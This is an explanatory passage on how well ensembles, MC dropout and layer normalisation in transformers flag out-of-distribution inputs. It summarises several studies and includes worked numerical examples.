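In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network width and the amount of training data. They tested MC dropout and ensembles of ten fully connected networks, with images of clothing as the far inputs for MNIST and images of house numbers for CIFAR-10. "Epistemic uncertainty" is their term for disagreement, again measured by mutual information.

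On MNIST, the networks always disagreed more about clothing than about digits, but this difference shrank as the ensemble's networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images and small networks trained on many images disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, detection based on disagreement was worse than chance. Large networks with plenty of training data detected house numbers well.

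The "hole" in the title refers to the low disagreement of large networks trained on little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected disagreement to be highest. They found it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On far inputs, the low disagreement meant that images of house numbers were not detected as out-of-distribution.

Ensemble members can agree because they all make low-confidence predictions, as networks trained on very few images may well have done. Low disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that these networks were overconfident.

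### Dropout's confident regions

Adding dropout runs has the same limited effect as adding ensemble members. Extra runs only reduce the random variation of the averaged prediction around the average over all possible masks. Fellaji and Pennerath switched off half the units in both hidden layers and got the same results with 10 and 30 runs.

The dropout rate could matter more, because it changes the masks themselves. At a rate of 0.5, each run uses only half the network's units. The experiments described so far used rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but their architectures and training sets also differed, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the rate. On MNIST, Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement fell as networks got wider, for both dropout and ensembles. The gap in disagreement between clothing and digits shrank less visibly for dropout than for ensembles, but they suspect it would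 also shrink in still larger networks.

Where the dropout layers go also seems to matter. In the 2019 benchmark, dropout in only the last layer did worse than an ordinary single network on house numbers.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, looked for inputs on which dropout stays certain. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image into two numbers and turn any pair of numbers back into an image, so that every point on a plane corresponds to an image. Points near the training data produce recognisable digits, while many points farther away produce meaningless shapes. They then ran a dropout network on images from across the plane.

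The network was usually uncertain just outside the training data. Farther away, though, there were "holes" where it made very confident predictions about nonsense images, including one meaningless shape that it classified as a 2.

Agreement between dropout masks does not always mean a confident prediction. Smith and Gal also found large regions far from the data where the masks agreed but the averaged prediction had high entropy. In those regions, every mask gave a similarly uncertain prediction, which is a good response to a meaningless image.

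A follow-up, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower method that samples complete sets of weights according to how plausible they are given the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not have the same holes, so a network averaged over its weights need not have them. Dropout's limited range of masks is a likely cause.

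The holes also allow a simple attack. Gal and Smith placed a grid over the map and measured the dropout network's disagreement at each point. Among the points with low disagreement, they picked those farthest from any training image. Some of the images at these points were meaningless but got a high class probability. The three published examples were chosen by hand, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

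Both papers found that combining several dropout networks with different random starts covered some of the holes, although some confident regions remained. Gal and Smith also report that this combination had fewer holes than an ensemble of networks without dropout, so random starts and random masks can complement each other.

### Layer normalisation and transformers

Layer normalisation takes a list of values inside a network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For the values (1, 2, 3), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √(2/3), about 0.816, so the result is about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). For (100, 200, 300), the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 81.6, which gives the same result, as does any other positive multiple of (1, 2, 3). Networks also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes no noticeable difference when the values are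 large.

Normalisation removes the mechanism behind the theorem on scaled inputs only if it is in the right place. A transformer for images divides a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. A series of blocks then processes these lists, and each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In many transformers, each block normalises the values it reads but not the running total itself.

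According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), normalisation inside the blocks is not enough to limit the output, because the residual stream can carry large values past the normalisation layers. Normalising again just before the output does limit it.

When an image is multiplied by α, a patch's starting values are αu + b, where u depends on the pixels and b is a fixed offset. At large α, the offset hardly matters, so each block receives nearly the same normalised values whatever α is, and adds a limited amount to the total. The total keeps growing with α, and the last normalisation divides by its size, so the blocks' contributions become negligible and the final values depend almost entirely on u. Many image transformers instead compute the answer from an extra list of values that doesn't start from pixels, where the blocks' contributions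 don't fade in this way. Confidence levels off as α grows in both designs.

Over a moderate range of scales, a transformer can learn to reduce the influence of the residual stream. In the experiments in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, produced larger values than those already in the residual stream. A simpler model without a residual stream easily learned to ignore scale, and its only error came from the fixed offset at the input.

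None of this determines where confidence levels off, and that level can be high. A normalised list of n values has length √n, so, ignoring any fixed offsets, the gap between two logits is at most √n times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. With 768 values, a common size for image transformers, √n is about 27.7. If the difference has length 0.25, the gap can reach 6.9. With ten classes, a logit that leads each of the others by 6.8 gives a confidence of 0.99.

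Normalisation allows an ensemble's confidence to fall lower. If five ReLU networks each assign a probability of 1 to a single class, their averaged confidence cannot be below 0.2. Transformers with a final normalisation can each keep their probability spread across the classes, so the averaged confidence of five of them could in principle be as low as 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

Ziomek and colleagues prove more broadly that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's expected output bounded for every possible input. The expectation is over random initialisations, so it describes an infinitely large ensemble that averages raw outputs instead of class probabilities. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which makes it much too loose to guarantee low confidence.

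Their experiments used ordinary finite networks for regression. In one-dimensional tests, the outputs of ReLU networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training data indefinitely, while those of networks with one normalisation layer soon levelled off. If a classifier's logits also levelled off outside the training data, they could still do so at values that give high confidence.

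A bound that applies to very large inputs also doesn't lower confidence on ordinary noise or unrelated photographs, because these inputs are not unusually large. Kirsch tested a pretrained vision transformer, MaxViT, by treating predictions from different parts of an image as an ensemble. But his test images were new photographs of the classes the model had learned, so the results don't show how confident it would be on noise or scaled inputs.
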